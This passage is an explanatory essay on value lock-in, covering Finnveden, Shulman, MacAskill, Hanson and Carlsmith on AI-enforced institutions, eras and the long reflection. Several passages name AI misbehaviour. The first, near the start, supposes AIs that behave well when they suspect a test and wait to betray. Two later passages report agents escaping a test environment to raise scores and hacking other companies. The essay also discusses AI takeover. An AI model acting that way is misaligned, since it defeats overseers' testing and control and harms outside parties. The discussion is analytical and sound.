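With one check a year, seven copies would bring the yearly chance of losing the data below 1 in 1.4 million, the level needed for an even chance of lasting a million years. Real data consists of many pieces, each of which could fail, but error-correcting codes protect long messages with much less extra storage than plain copying needs. The calculation depends on the copies failing independently. One fire could destroy all seven copies if they were in the same building, so the institution would spread them around the world.

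### Keeping the enforcers loyal

Even with perfect storage, an institution's values could change, because the AI systems that run it have to learn about the world, and learning might change their goals. Human values seem hard to separate from people's habits and beliefs. If an AGI's values are similar, nobody can be sure that learning a new fact or skill won't change them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several precautions against drift. The institution could frequently reset its AI systems to an earlier, thoroughly tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, describe the situation to each in a different order, and see whether they agreed. In jobs that require long experience, such as research, less experienced copies could supervise the researcher and approve each new idea. The supervisors would know less about the subject but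 would have had less chance to drift.

The institution could also test its AI systems in simulated crises. An AI that wanted to betray the institution might behave well whenever it suspected a test and wait for a situation that the testers couldn't simulate. The testers would therefore need to read the system's internal computations well enough to notice such a plan.

If an argument kept changing the minds of the AIs that heard it, a sufficiently cautious institution could stop them from hearing it. The institution could also halt philosophy, or even technological progress, so that nobody met a question the founders had not already answered. An incoherent set of values could survive this way, because nobody would be allowed to discover what was wrong with it.

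This is the weakest part of the case, as Finnveden and his colleagues acknowledge. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every possible source of drift. They also have to assume that people learn to build AGI that reliably pursues the goals its designers intend. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's testing environment in 2026 to improve their scores show that developers have not yet learned how. An institution that already ruled the world would have an easier task than today's companies, because it could use slow and expensive methods without losing customers. Finnveden and his colleagues add that failure probably wouldn't bring back ordinary human politics, since AI systems with unintended goals might take control instead.

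### Surviving disasters and rivals

Natural disasters look like a smaller problem. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for the chance that natural disasters will cause human extinction or permanent collapse this century. If that rate stayed constant, humans would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million years. An AI civilisation could do better because it would not catch diseases and could use nuclear power or stored fuel to keep running through the years of darkness after an asteroid impact. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years, so the institution would need to move some of its copies elsewhere before then.

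They address human opposition by assuming an institution that already dominates the world's economy and armed forces. If loyal AI systems did all the essential work, strikes and mutinies couldn't hurt it. The institution would only have to stop people from building terrible weapons, founding a rival power or escaping into space.

In an extreme case, it could assign an AI to watch every person all the time. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the processing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times the world's present output. But computation has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper each decade. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be about 6 per cent of present output, and a society with AGI would probably be much richer than today's.

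Finnveden and his colleagues are most confident that lock-in is possible for a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology altogether. Such a civilisation would have blocked the next era as well as locked in its values. A society that wanted to last for trillions of years would need to travel in space and would face more surprises. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and his colleagues think lock-in for that long is also more likely than not to be possible, but they describe the argument as robust only for a probability of at least 20 per cent.

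### How a short hold on power could become a long one

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill adds several ways values could last. People who lived indefinitely could keep power indefinitely. A believer might alter his own mind so that no evidence could weaken his faith. Rulers could also design their successors. Most new minds will probably be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and a dictator would not need to spy on his subjects if they were all built to love him.

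He doesn't think lock-in requires a single world ruler. Two countries could agree on a treaty and build it into the goals of every military and police AI on both sides, if each could inspect the other's systems. This would provide the binding promise that rulers and states have lacked. In the four-era example, such a promise would have let the people of era 1 move safely to era 2.

No one would need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can probably keep power for ten years. It uses those years to secure another 20, then those 20 to secure 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* he suggests that short periods of moral reflection could be extended in the same way.

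Even with longer terms, such a government can become permanent only if its chance of losing power in each term keeps falling. If that chance stays at 10 per cent, the government has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten terms, or 10,230 years, and will almost certainly fall eventually. If the chance halves with each term, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. The argument therefore depends on whether rulers can reduce the danger faster than new dangers appear.

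MacAskill expects rulers to have the opportunity to secure their power soon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI researchers could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, while human decisions would not speed up as much. The paper compares this to living through the last hundred years of inventions while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. MacAskill thinks rulers would be tempted to secure their power during such upheaval just to stay safe, and that they could then extend it.

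He estimates that the expected variance in how good the future turns out to be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. He doesn't derive this figure from a model, so it is best read as a sign of how seriously he takes the possibility.

### Hanson's objections and the replies to them

Hanson is much less convinced. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he objects that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age as an animal does, but it consistently gets worse as programmers keep changing it. Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* lists research on both subjects, including studies of how software design decays and how firms' productivity changes with age.

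The following year, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answered the part of this objection about values fairly well. A firm's values change partly because new people join it, and it has no copy of its founder to consult. The institution they describe would have such a copy, and the institution could replace any official whose values had drifted.

They have less to say about decay. An institution could keep its goals intact and still become worse at achieving them, just as an old program can stop working when the systems around it change. Restoring the original version would help only if the world had stayed much the same. Their reply is therefore strongest for a civilisation that has stopped developing, and weaker for one that wants both fixed values and continuing progress. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson adds that stronger government could reduce competition between cultures, which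 has kept them fairly well adapted. Without that competition, a culture might drift far into harmful habits before anything forced it to change.

Hanson also thinks lock-in of the kind MacAskill fears requires somebody to take over the world. He says the only scenario MacAskill mentions that seems capable of this is "foom", the sudden self-improvement of a single AI, which Hanson has long considered unlikely. Finnveden and his colleagues describe what a dominant institution could do if most of the world's powers agreed to create one, or if it arose in some other way, but they don't try to refute Hanson's argument.

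MacAskill's 2025 essay replies that if AI makes growth accelerate, a small lead could become decisive even if no single AI leaps ahead overnight. Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* (2021) similarly suggests that a country a few months ahead in AI research could gain the equivalent of a lead of several centuries. Hanson's own numbers give this some support, since a small em economy that doubled every month would outweigh the rest of the world in less than seven months. They don't show that one government would control that economy, though, and Hanson expects fierce competition within it.

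His third objection is that no power on Earth could rule forever, because it would meet expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and his colleagues accept this, and name aliens as the thing most likely to disrupt an otherwise successful lock-in. But a billion years is about 100,000 times as long as people have farmed, so the objection matters little to anyone worried about the next million years.

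MacAskill's book suggested giving central institutions enough power to slow change and limit competition between values, so that bad values wouldn't win. Hanson's last criticism is that such institutions are the most likely to lock values in. MacAskill had noticed part of this problem and called it the "lock-in paradox", because people might have to lock in some institutions to keep anyone from locking in everything else. In his 2025 essay, he also treats the concentration of power as a serious danger, and warns that people who become dictators are unusually likely to be cruel and that nobody around them can press them to justify their moral views. These warnings don't show how to make a central institution strong enough to prevent lock-in but too weak to cause it.

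### How competition could fix values

According to Hanson, MacAskill conflates two processes that could end with stable values. One is a takeover by a power whose values don't change. The other is competition between many groups, which needs no ruler. If the surroundings stay stable for long enough, the values best at surviving and spreading could become the most common.

This could happen even if the advantage were small. Suppose one person in a million holds values that make their group grow 1 per cent faster each year than everyone else. If they pass those values on, they will outnumber everyone else in about 1,400 years. In a changing world, some invention would probably have given different values the advantage by then. If inventions stopped coming, the same values would keep spreading until hardly anyone held any others.

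Karnofsky calls this outcome "predictable competitive dynamics". He thinks the beings who filled the galaxy might be the most ambitious, productive and aggressive ones, and might do little except compete for resources. This would be an evolutionary future in Assadi's sense, except that it would have stopped evolving.

A takeover could preserve almost any values, including ones that could not survive competition, which would preserve only values that helped their holders spread. Lock-in through competition would also not require anyone to block an era. Hanson guesses that strong central regulators would make values uniform much sooner than competition would, which is why he fears regulation more.

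Advanced AI might make competition less likely to produce uniform values. If any group could build AIs that were equally good at gathering resources whatever their final goals, a group that valued poetry could compete as well as one that valued growth, but the poetry group would have to put off most of the poetry until it was safe. Which values survived would then depend more on who started with the most resources.

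Karnofsky adds a third possibility, in which unpredictable change continues, perhaps because people have deliberately acted to protect it. Hanson offered a gloomier version in October 2026, writing that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find new ways to drive cultural adaptation. In that case, nobody's values and few blocks would last.

### The expected number of further eras

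Suppose that at each transition there is the same chance *b* that people permanently block the next era. Let *E* be the expected number of eras still to come. With chance 1 − *b* the next era arrives, and its people then face the same choice, so

E = (1 − b)(1 + E), which gives E = (1 − b)/b.

| Chance of a permanent block at each transition | Expected further eras | Chance of none | Chance of ten or more |
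|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 9 | 10% | 35% |
| 25% | 3 | 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 0.1% |

Nobody has a good estimate of *b*, and the average number of further eras is very sensitive to it. Someone who thought *b* was equally likely to be 1 per cent or 50 per cent should expect 50 further eras on average, but with an even chance of four or fewer. The average is high only because some possible histories are very long.

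The chance of a block may rise if people get better at coordinating. If it were 10 per cent at the next transition, 20 per cent at the one after that, and so on up to 100 per cent at the tenth, the expected number of further eras would be about 2.7, compared with nine if the chance stayed at 10 per cent. Even a fairly gradual improvement in coordination could therefore end the series early.

Blocking the next era could also get harder, perhaps because each new era grows faster and leaves less time to react. If *b* started at 10 per cent and halved at every transition, there would be an 81 per cent chance that nobody ever managed a permanent block. The arithmetic is the same as for the government that halves its chance of losing power each term.

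This matters for an argument that Karnofsky and Finnveden and colleagues both make. A society that hasn't locked in its values could do so in any year, and may never be able to undo it. If the chance of lock-in is the same every year, it will almost certainly happen eventually. But that doesn't follow if the chance keeps falling fast enough. Finnveden and colleagues answer that if lock-in ever became permanently unlikely, something must have made society stable in at least that respect.

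Blocks that break have a large effect too. Let *h* be the chance that a block, once in place, holds forever, and suppose the next era follows whenever one breaks. Only a share *bh* of transitions then end the series, and the expected number of further eras is

(1 − bh)/(bh).

If people block half of all transitions but only a fifth of the blocks hold, *bh* is 10 per cent and the expected number of further eras is nine, the same as if they had permanently blocked one transition in ten. About four of the nine eras would arrive late, after a block had broken. If each broken block had lasted 1,000 years, together they would add 4,000 years of delay without changing which era came last.

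Extinction would also end the series. *The Time of Perils* (2025), a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, notes that a 17 per cent risk of extinction or irreversible collapse each century would add up to 84 per cent over 1,000 years. If each era carried one such 17 per cent risk and *b* was 10 per cent, the expected number of further eras would fall from nine to about three.

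### Eras that last a year or two

Many more eras could pass in a short time. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson extrapolates from past eras and guesses that an em era might last only a year or two. Nine eras of two years each would take 18 years.

An era of one or two years would seem much longer to the ems. Hanson said on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that a typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed and so experience about a century in each month-long doubling of the economy. At that speed, the era would give typical ems 1,000 to 2,000 years of experience. They could hold hundreds of elections about whether to allow the next era while ordinary humans held one or none. Even if humans still owned much of the economy, they would have little chance to take part in the decision.

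Short eras also weaken any argument that relies on a fixed yearly chance of lock-in. A 1 per cent chance in each calendar year would add up to only 2 per cent over a two-year em era. The same chance in each year an em experiences would make lock-in during that era nearly certain. Years experienced by ems are the better measure if lock-in depends mainly on ems' political decisions, and calendar years are if it depends on something slow, such as building in space.

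Ems who wanted to block the next era would have to know what to stop. Hanson's *A Post-Em-Era Hint* points out that a pair of innovations in calculating and communicating appeared around the middle of each past era: reasoning and language among foragers, writing and mathematics among farmers, and computers and electronic communication in industry. None of them changed the growth rate at the time, but the eras that followed are hard to imagine without them. Farmers who wanted to prevent industry might have had to ban mathematics thousands of years before anyone built a steam engine. For the em era, Hanson suggests a language for sharing brain states or a better kind of prediction market as candidates. He considers this a weak inference from three cases.

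### Blocks across many stars

Settlement in space would make a block harder to enforce. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a government at one end could wait up to 200,000 years for an answer from the other. If a settlement entered a new era in which its economy doubled every month, help would arrive far too late, so enforcers would have to be there already. For a million independent settlements to have an even chance of all keeping a block, each could have at most about a 1 in 1.4 million chance of breaking it.

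Values might be easier to spread than obedience. Finnveden and his colleagues think each expedition could carry an exact copy of the original values, along with rules for settling disagreements if two groups met again. The settlements wouldn't need to communicate, because loyal enforcers in each would reach similar decisions independently. A power that wanted a lasting block would therefore need to lock in its values before it let anyone leave.

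If many groups with different values left for other stars, no single set of values would prevail everywhere. But each group could still lock in its own, especially if star systems were easy to defend, and some systems could pass through many more eras than others. MacAskill expects the original division of the stars would then matter for as long as civilisation lasted. He also thinks this division could come soon after a rapid advance in AI, because a few minutes or hours of the Sun's energy would probably be enough to send small craft towards every star system in the galaxy and every reachable galaxy beyond it.

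### Running out of things to invent

The series could also end without a block. Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* reports Hanson's argument that people will eventually find most of the useful designs that physics allows. After that, there would always be more designs to search, but improvements would come astronomically more slowly. Virtual worlds could become more detailed without limit, but creatures like humans would benefit less and less from the extra detail.

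Growth would probably slow long before a million years had passed. After about 266 doublings, output would have multiplied by 10⁸⁰, and there are only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. That would take about 5,300 years if output doubled every 20 years, or 22 years if it doubled every month. Since past eras lasted roughly eight doublings each, there may be room for about 33 more eras.

Such a limit hardly matters if blocks are common. With a 10 per cent chance of a block at each transition, a limit of 33 eras lowers the expected number from 9 to 8.7. With a 1 per cent chance, it lowers the number from 99 to 28, and the series would most likely end because people had run out of inventions. Without new inventions, one of the main causes of changing values would be gone. Competition could then settle on the fittest values, and a ruler who wanted to fix a different set would face fewer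 surprises.

### The values of the first era able to block

If a block ends the series, the values that last will be those of whoever held power in the first era that was both able and willing to stop its successor, provided that era also kept its own values from changing. This process doesn't favour good values. MacAskill's examples of people who tried to lock in their beliefs include Pope Innocent III, whose crusade killed about 200,000 members of a Christian sect in southern France, and Mary I of England, who burned Protestants. If medieval rulers had possessed loyal machines and perfect records, people might still live under lords who considered obedience the highest virtue.

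The process may favour an unwillingness to change. Eras whose people welcome their successors are replaced, however good their values were, and the series ends with an era whose people refuse to give way. Nine tolerant eras in a row can't prevent the people of the tenth from blocking an eleventh, because the earlier eras are gone by then.

If *b* is constant, the present era is more likely to be the last than any other single era. With *b* at 10 per cent, the present era has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, the next has 9 per cent and the one after that has 8.1 per cent. If *b* instead rises by 10 points at each transition, the chances are 10, 18 and 21.6 per cent, and the era most likely to make its values permanent is two transitions away. People today may therefore have less reason to fear a block by their own era than one by successors whose values they can't foresee.

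Which era came first would matter less if careful moral thinking led people from any starting point to similar conclusions. Finnveden and his colleagues consider this possible, but such convergence could help only if those in charge kept thinking, because an institution that had banned philosophy to protect its values would never find out that they were wrong.

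## Whether an era should stop its successors

Most people in industrial societies are glad that neither foragers nor farmers stopped the eras that followed. It seems to follow that people today should let the next era come too. This is the symmetry argument. It concedes that each era might have wanted to block the next, but says that each would have been wrong to do so. Written out in full, it has four steps:

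1. People today are glad that earlier eras did not block later ones.
2. Their gladness is evidence that the changes were real improvements.
3. The next change will resemble the earlier ones.
4. So the next change will probably be an improvement, and people today should not block it.

Steps 2 and 3 are easy to leave unstated, and both are doubtful.

### Whether gladness shows improvement

In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes the second step. He argues that people tend to be glad of whatever produced them, even if the result is terrible. If people today accidentally created a future full of beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would also be glad that nobody had interfered.

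The same reasoning could also justify blocking the next era. Suppose foragers had banned farming ten thousand years ago and the ban had held. Their descendants would still be foraging, would probably be disgusted by the idea of kings, and would be glad of the ban. They could argue that they owed their own descendants another ban.

People today are also glad of farming largely because industry came after it, but most farmers never saw industry. A serf in the year 1000 had neither a forager's leisure nor a modern hospital, and if history had stopped then, the case for letting farming happen would look much weaker. Foragers deciding whether to allow farming would have had to judge it without knowing what would follow.

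Someone might defend the symmetry argument on grounds of fairness, without relying on its second step. People today enjoy a world that earlier people might have refused them, so perhaps they owe the next era the same chance. But foragers and farmers couldn't have foreseen or prevented what came next, so they made no knowing sacrifice that people today must repay. It is also hard to say whom a block would wrong, since the people it prevented would never exist.

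### Whether the next change will resemble earlier ones

The third step relies on just two transitions between human eras. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to extrapolate from a few cases. If both transitions were improvements, the rule gives the next one a (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75 per cent, chance of being an improvement. If farming was a mistake, as Jared Diamond believes, the chance falls to 50 per cent. Both figures depend on the next transition being the same sort of event as the last two.

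One difference is speed. Hanson (2012), in a comment on a paper about an intelligence explosion, noted that faster change leaves older generations sharing the world with younger, more powerful ones whose values they dislike. Farming took thousands of years to produce kings, so the first people to plant crops never had to live under one, but people today may have to live among their successors.

Another difference is that all the earlier successors were human. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thinks human biology strongly favours certain values, and that AI systems need not have the same bias. He thinks AI's arrival could turn out much worse by today's values than farming did by foragers' values.

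Garfinkel nevertheless objects to describing this danger as humanity losing control of its future, because no generation has ever had that control. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that states would form or that slavery would become common. People might instead lose a rare opportunity to take control, by coordinating closely and then locking some things in. Even if AI systems did what their users wanted, people could miss this opportunity for political reasons, as they did in 1946 when the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons failed.

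Garfinkel adds that missing the opportunity would be bad only if the people who took it would have chosen a better future than the one coming anyway. The same condition applies to blocking the next era. People who dislike that era still need a reason to think what they would put in its place is better.

### Hanson's case for artificial descendants

Hanson expects the future we are already heading toward to be fairly good, even if machines run it. In his 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he argues that AIs will be humanity's descendants, and that people fear them because they picture rival aliens instead.

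Hanson defines a person's "genes" broadly, as whatever parts of them shape their behaviour and their descendants' behaviour. By this definition, most human genes have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship, art, law and curiosity so that AIs can share people's world, and AIs will tend to pass these on when they help build better AIs. Hanson concludes that AIs will carry people's genes in this sense, and that natural selection favours creatures who support their descendants, however strange those descendants are.

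Hanson compares the fear of AI to a proposal that nobody should ever leave Earth. Space is much bigger than Earth, so people living there would eventually dominate and might even kill everyone who stayed behind. He thinks it is a mistake to take Earth's side in this rivalry before any space people exist, because they would be the descendants of people on Earth. He wants people to let AIs adapt to their new worlds and choose what they become.

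Natural selection can explain why people care about their descendants, but it can't show what they ought to want. Using contraception goes against natural selection but isn't necessarily wrong. The comparison with space also depends on how dangerous the emigrants are. If they were likely to come back and kill everyone, people on Earth would have a good reason to keep them at home, even if the emigrants were their descendants.

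Hanson argued in 2023 that AIs were far from able or inclined to kill everyone, partly because developers tested them so closely. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, which gives some reason to doubt that testing is enough.

Hanson also thinks the usual case against AI proves too much. Pessimists argue that AIs will kill humans to get what they want, and that happy or valuable minds are so rare that training is unlikely to produce one. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson replies that the same argument would apply to any descendants changed by training or natural selection, including human ones. He takes this as a reason to reject the argument, but someone could instead accept it and worry about human descendants too.

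### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith disputes what Hanson says about AIs. He argues that training an AI to fit into the human economy doesn't guarantee that its values will be like human ones, and that laws may stop protecting humans if AIs hold most of the real power. He also thinks some differences justify fear. For example, someone who learns that a neighbour enjoys murder can try to restrain him without being a bigot.

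Carlsmith is more interested in Hanson's claim that human values will drift very far even without AI. If that drift leads future humans to create a world as worthless by present standards as one full of paperclips, he thinks anyone who cares whether the future has value has a reason to exert more control over it. This applies to human descendants as well as artificial ones.

This wouldn't have to fix people's present opinions forever, since they could leave room for any moral progress they would endorse after thinking it over. Carlsmith also denies that choosing which people will exist amounts to brainwashing them. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. Someone who diverts it to a button that creates Bill, who cares about moral duties, has not brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. He admits that present AI training is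 a harder case, since it doesn't create a mind from scratch.

Carlsmith then tests the symmetry argument differently, by asking whether the ancient Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they didn't control the future, rather than whether people today are glad. Aristotle defended slavery. If he would have changed his mind after hearing the case against it, then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. People today could conclude that they should leave their descendants free to reason, but they would have no similar grounds for accepting changes that come from competition or accident.

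Hanson denies that reason had much to do with how values changed. If he is right, Aristotle might have stayed horrified by the modern world however long he thought about it. In that case, people today who follow the Greeks' example and leave the future alone should expect a future that would horrify them even after full reflection. Carlsmith asks why that would be good.

Much therefore depends on whether earlier people would have come to accept later values for reasons they recognised as good. Carlsmith suspects Hanson exaggerates how horrified the Greeks or hunter-gatherers would be on reflection, but nobody can ask them. He is still uneasy about controlling the values of future people, and thinks people who work on AI alignment should be too.

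### Value erosion

People who accept Carlsmith's argument still need a way to get more control without doing harm. Assadi discusses this problem as "value erosion", a term he credits to Allan Dafoe, another AI governance researcher. Value erosion happens when competition permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could have achieved. An evolutionary future could still turn out well, and would count as value erosion only if it fell far short of the best possible future.

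Assadi thinks this is plausible because the traits that help a group spread are not always good ones. Evolution has produced many good things, but it would be surprising if success in competition always matched moral value. He mentions an extreme possibility suggested by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which digital minds gradually lose consciousness because it doesn't help them work, and their economy could keep growing without any conscious beings to benefit from it.

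Whether anyone could prevent this is another matter. Assadi measures how much an effort could achieve as

tractability = P(value erosion) − P(value erosion, given an effort to stop it).

He expects the difference to be much smaller than it is for more sudden risks. The people most worried about value erosion tend to believe that competition shapes history more than leaders do. If they are right, they should also doubt their own ability to change its course.

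An effort to stop competition might also make other things worse. A world government could end competition but also become a global tyranny. Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan's argument that such a tyranny might be unusually stable, because its rulers would see no better way of life elsewhere and their economy could stagnate without falling behind anyone. They could therefore follow the rule "Avoid all change", which is easier to apply than a rule against only the changes that threaten their power.

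Suppose an effort lowers the chance of value erosion from 34 to 30 per cent but raises the chance of permanent tyranny from 5 to 7 per cent. The first risk falls by 4 points and the second rises by 2, so the effort is worthwhile only if tyranny would be less than twice as bad as value erosion. These numbers are invented, and Assadi doesn't try to say how bad an evolutionary future would be. He suggests that coordination between independent states may be more promising than world government.

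### The long reflection and the lock-in paradox

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose that humanity should gain control of its future before deciding what to do with it. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides the task into three phases. In the first, people reduce the risk of extinction and other permanent catastrophes to a low level and keep it there. In the second, the long reflection, they spend a long time working out what is valuable. Only in the third do they try to achieve it. Ord argues that before taking any bold step that could lock in much of the future, such as redesigning human biology, people should be confident about what they broadly want.

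Supporters disagree about how long the long reflection should take. Hanson, who attacks the proposal in his 2021 Overcoming Bias post *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, quotes suggestions ranging from centuries to millions of years. MacAskill has imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which would be only 0.001 per cent of humanity's time if it survives for a billion years.

A temporary long reflection would delay the next era rather than block it. It might also prevent a hasty lock-in, because nobody could spread one set of values across space before others had a chance to question them.

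In *What We Owe the Future*, which Hanson quotes at length in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill says he would want people to be able to speak freely and move between societies fairly easily. He would also want more cultural and political variety than there is now. International rules might stop any one country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest.

Making such rules permanent would itself be a form of lock-in, which MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox. He argues that if people fixed nothing, the ideologies that brought the most military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would eventually suppress the others. People would therefore have to choose what to lock in before doing the reflection that was supposed to guide that choice.

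Some of MacAskill's rules could also undermine each other. He thinks migration provides evidence about which societies are better to live in, but *The long reflection as the great stagnation* points out that a limit on population could stop people from moving to the best ones. The United States might have to stop immigration as soon as the reflection began, because it and its allies are already so powerful.

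Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) criticizes MacAskill for treating technology as the cause of lock-in and neglecting the institutions that let different cultures survive without constant war. If such institutions exist, they would be obvious candidates to make permanent. MacAskill still wants to keep the future open. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he argued against aiming at a specific utopia, because locking in today's best guesses could make errors permanent before anyone noticed them.

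### Why the long reflection might never end

A long reflection would need intrusive coordination, and Hanson argues in his post on Overcoming Bias that it would also change the people who lived through it. They would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group that wanted it to continue could block this, and the reflection might go on forever.

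These two problems would be much worse together than either would be alone. Suppose 50 groups must all agree to end the reflection, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that they all agree is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%.

If a vote took place every century and the chance of agreement stayed the same, there would be about a 55 per cent chance of ending the reflection within 1,000 years. A veto would then cause a long delay, but probably not a permanent one. If each generation were more attached to the static world than the last, the chance of agreement could keep falling, and the reflection might never end.

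One reply is that humans lived with very little change for most of their history, so they may be better suited to a static world than Hanson suggests. But if people are comfortable in a static world, they have less reason to end it. Another reply is that a long reflection could forbid only changes that can never be undone, while allowing many that are hard to undo. Hanson answers that with enough effort and coordination, people might be able to reverse almost anything short of extinction. A rule against only irreversible changes might therefore forbid very little.

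Some defenders of the reflection accept that it might never end and still prefer it to the alternatives, such as AI destroying humanity or ems losing most of what people now value. Hanson disagrees about the ems. He would prefer an unrestricted em era to an eternal reflection, and he isn't confident that any rules people adopted after reflecting would improve that era or later ones.

### Other problems with the long reflection

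The reflection could also end too soon. Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, notes that a 10,000-year reflection would require about 500 generations to make sacrifices for people very distant from them. Whoever broke the agreement to wait first might get to explore the galaxy before anyone else. If everyone expected somebody to break it, each group would see little point in waiting and have more reason to go first. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent this.

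His main objection is that the long reflection might require changes that it should examine before anyone makes them. People might need a world government to eliminate the risk of nuclear war, and they might need to live much longer to keep a reflection going for thousands of years. Aristotle may have defended slavery because his society depended on it, and the philosophers of the long reflection might defend whatever their own society depended on.

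Stocker considers whether computers could do the thinking instead. He cites estimates that all the human minds in history have performed about 10³⁶ computations, and that a computer the size of a planet could perform 10⁴² every second, enough to repeat all human thought in a millionth of a second. If the reflection took only a few days, rivals would have little time to break it. But people would first have to build the computer, and they could make irreversible mistakes before it was finished. Stocker also doubts that there is a single answer, because some good ways of life may be incompatible.

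*The long reflection as the great stagnation* argues that a static world would also make people worse at thinking. In the past, a tribe with false beliefs about hunting went hungry, and a firm that misunderstood its customers lost money. Without these pressures, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or because they make life difficult for people who reject them. If the economy stopped growing, one person could gain only at another's expense, and people would use moral arguments to compete for a larger share. The essay mentions that Japan under the Tokugawa shut out much of the world and made no great advance as a result. It recommends that people reflect while they keep growing richer and settle space.

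### Hanson on harmful cultural drift

Hanson has qualified his defence of unplanned change because of a similar concern about missing pressures. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that the world's dominant culture is probably drifting in a harmful direction because competition between groups is now too weak to correct it.

Foragers lived in bands of about 30 people. If a band adopted bad norms, better-adapted bands could replace it. Farming produced empires, which rose and fell in cycles of about 300 years, apparently often because their norms decayed. In the industrial era, firms' cultures decay too, but firms compete hard enough for their cultures to improve overall. Whole societies now face little of this competition. Travel and trade have merged the elites of different nations into something close to a single culture, and wealth and peace let harmful norms survive. About a century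 ago, people in this culture also stopped trying to preserve it and began to celebrate those who change it.

Hanson thinks the results plausibly include falling birth rates and a shift towards laziness and short-sightedness. He expects this civilisation to fall eventually, and others with very different values to replace it. AI wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a society of AIs would probably have the same problem with its culture.

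This view is compatible with what he calls his most confident prediction in the conversations Lantz reports, that people's descendants will be adapted to their circumstances. Badly adapted cultures will disappear, so the survivors will fit their world, though they may not be the heirs of today's dominant culture.

Hanson has not turned against artificial descendants either. In September 2026, he published a post called "Don't Other AIs" and, four days later, another called "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift". As the second title indicates, he can defend unplanned change that competition tests while criticising unplanned change that nothing tests.

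Hanson's later view weakens the second step of the symmetry argument. If people can happily approve of changes that are leading their civilisation to collapse, their approval is poor evidence of improvement, even by his standards. But the view gives him another reason to oppose blocking the next era, since a power strong enough to do so could suppress whatever competition between cultures remains. The long reflection would have the same problem for longer. If norms decay over about 300 years, as they did in empires, a reflection of 10,000 years would have time for about 33 such cycles.

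One remedy Hanson suggests is for a large group to adopt a measurable goal that it regards as sacred, such as bringing forward the date when a million people live in space, and to use futarchy to pursue it. A civilisation in decline probably couldn't reach such a goal, so the group would have to stop its culture from decaying. Hanson and Carlsmith would then both accept some steering of the future, but Hanson would judge it by whether the culture can survive, and Carlsmith by whether people would endorse the resulting future on reflection. Assadi's distinction between success and moral value applies here too, because a culture could succeed at settling space and still be terrible to live in.

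A reader of Hanson's post doubts that there is a single world culture, citing resurgent nationalism and the rivalry between Western republics, militant Islam and the Chinese state. If that reader is right, cultures still face some of the competition that Hanson thinks they have lost, and he has less reason to qualify his original defence of unplanned change.
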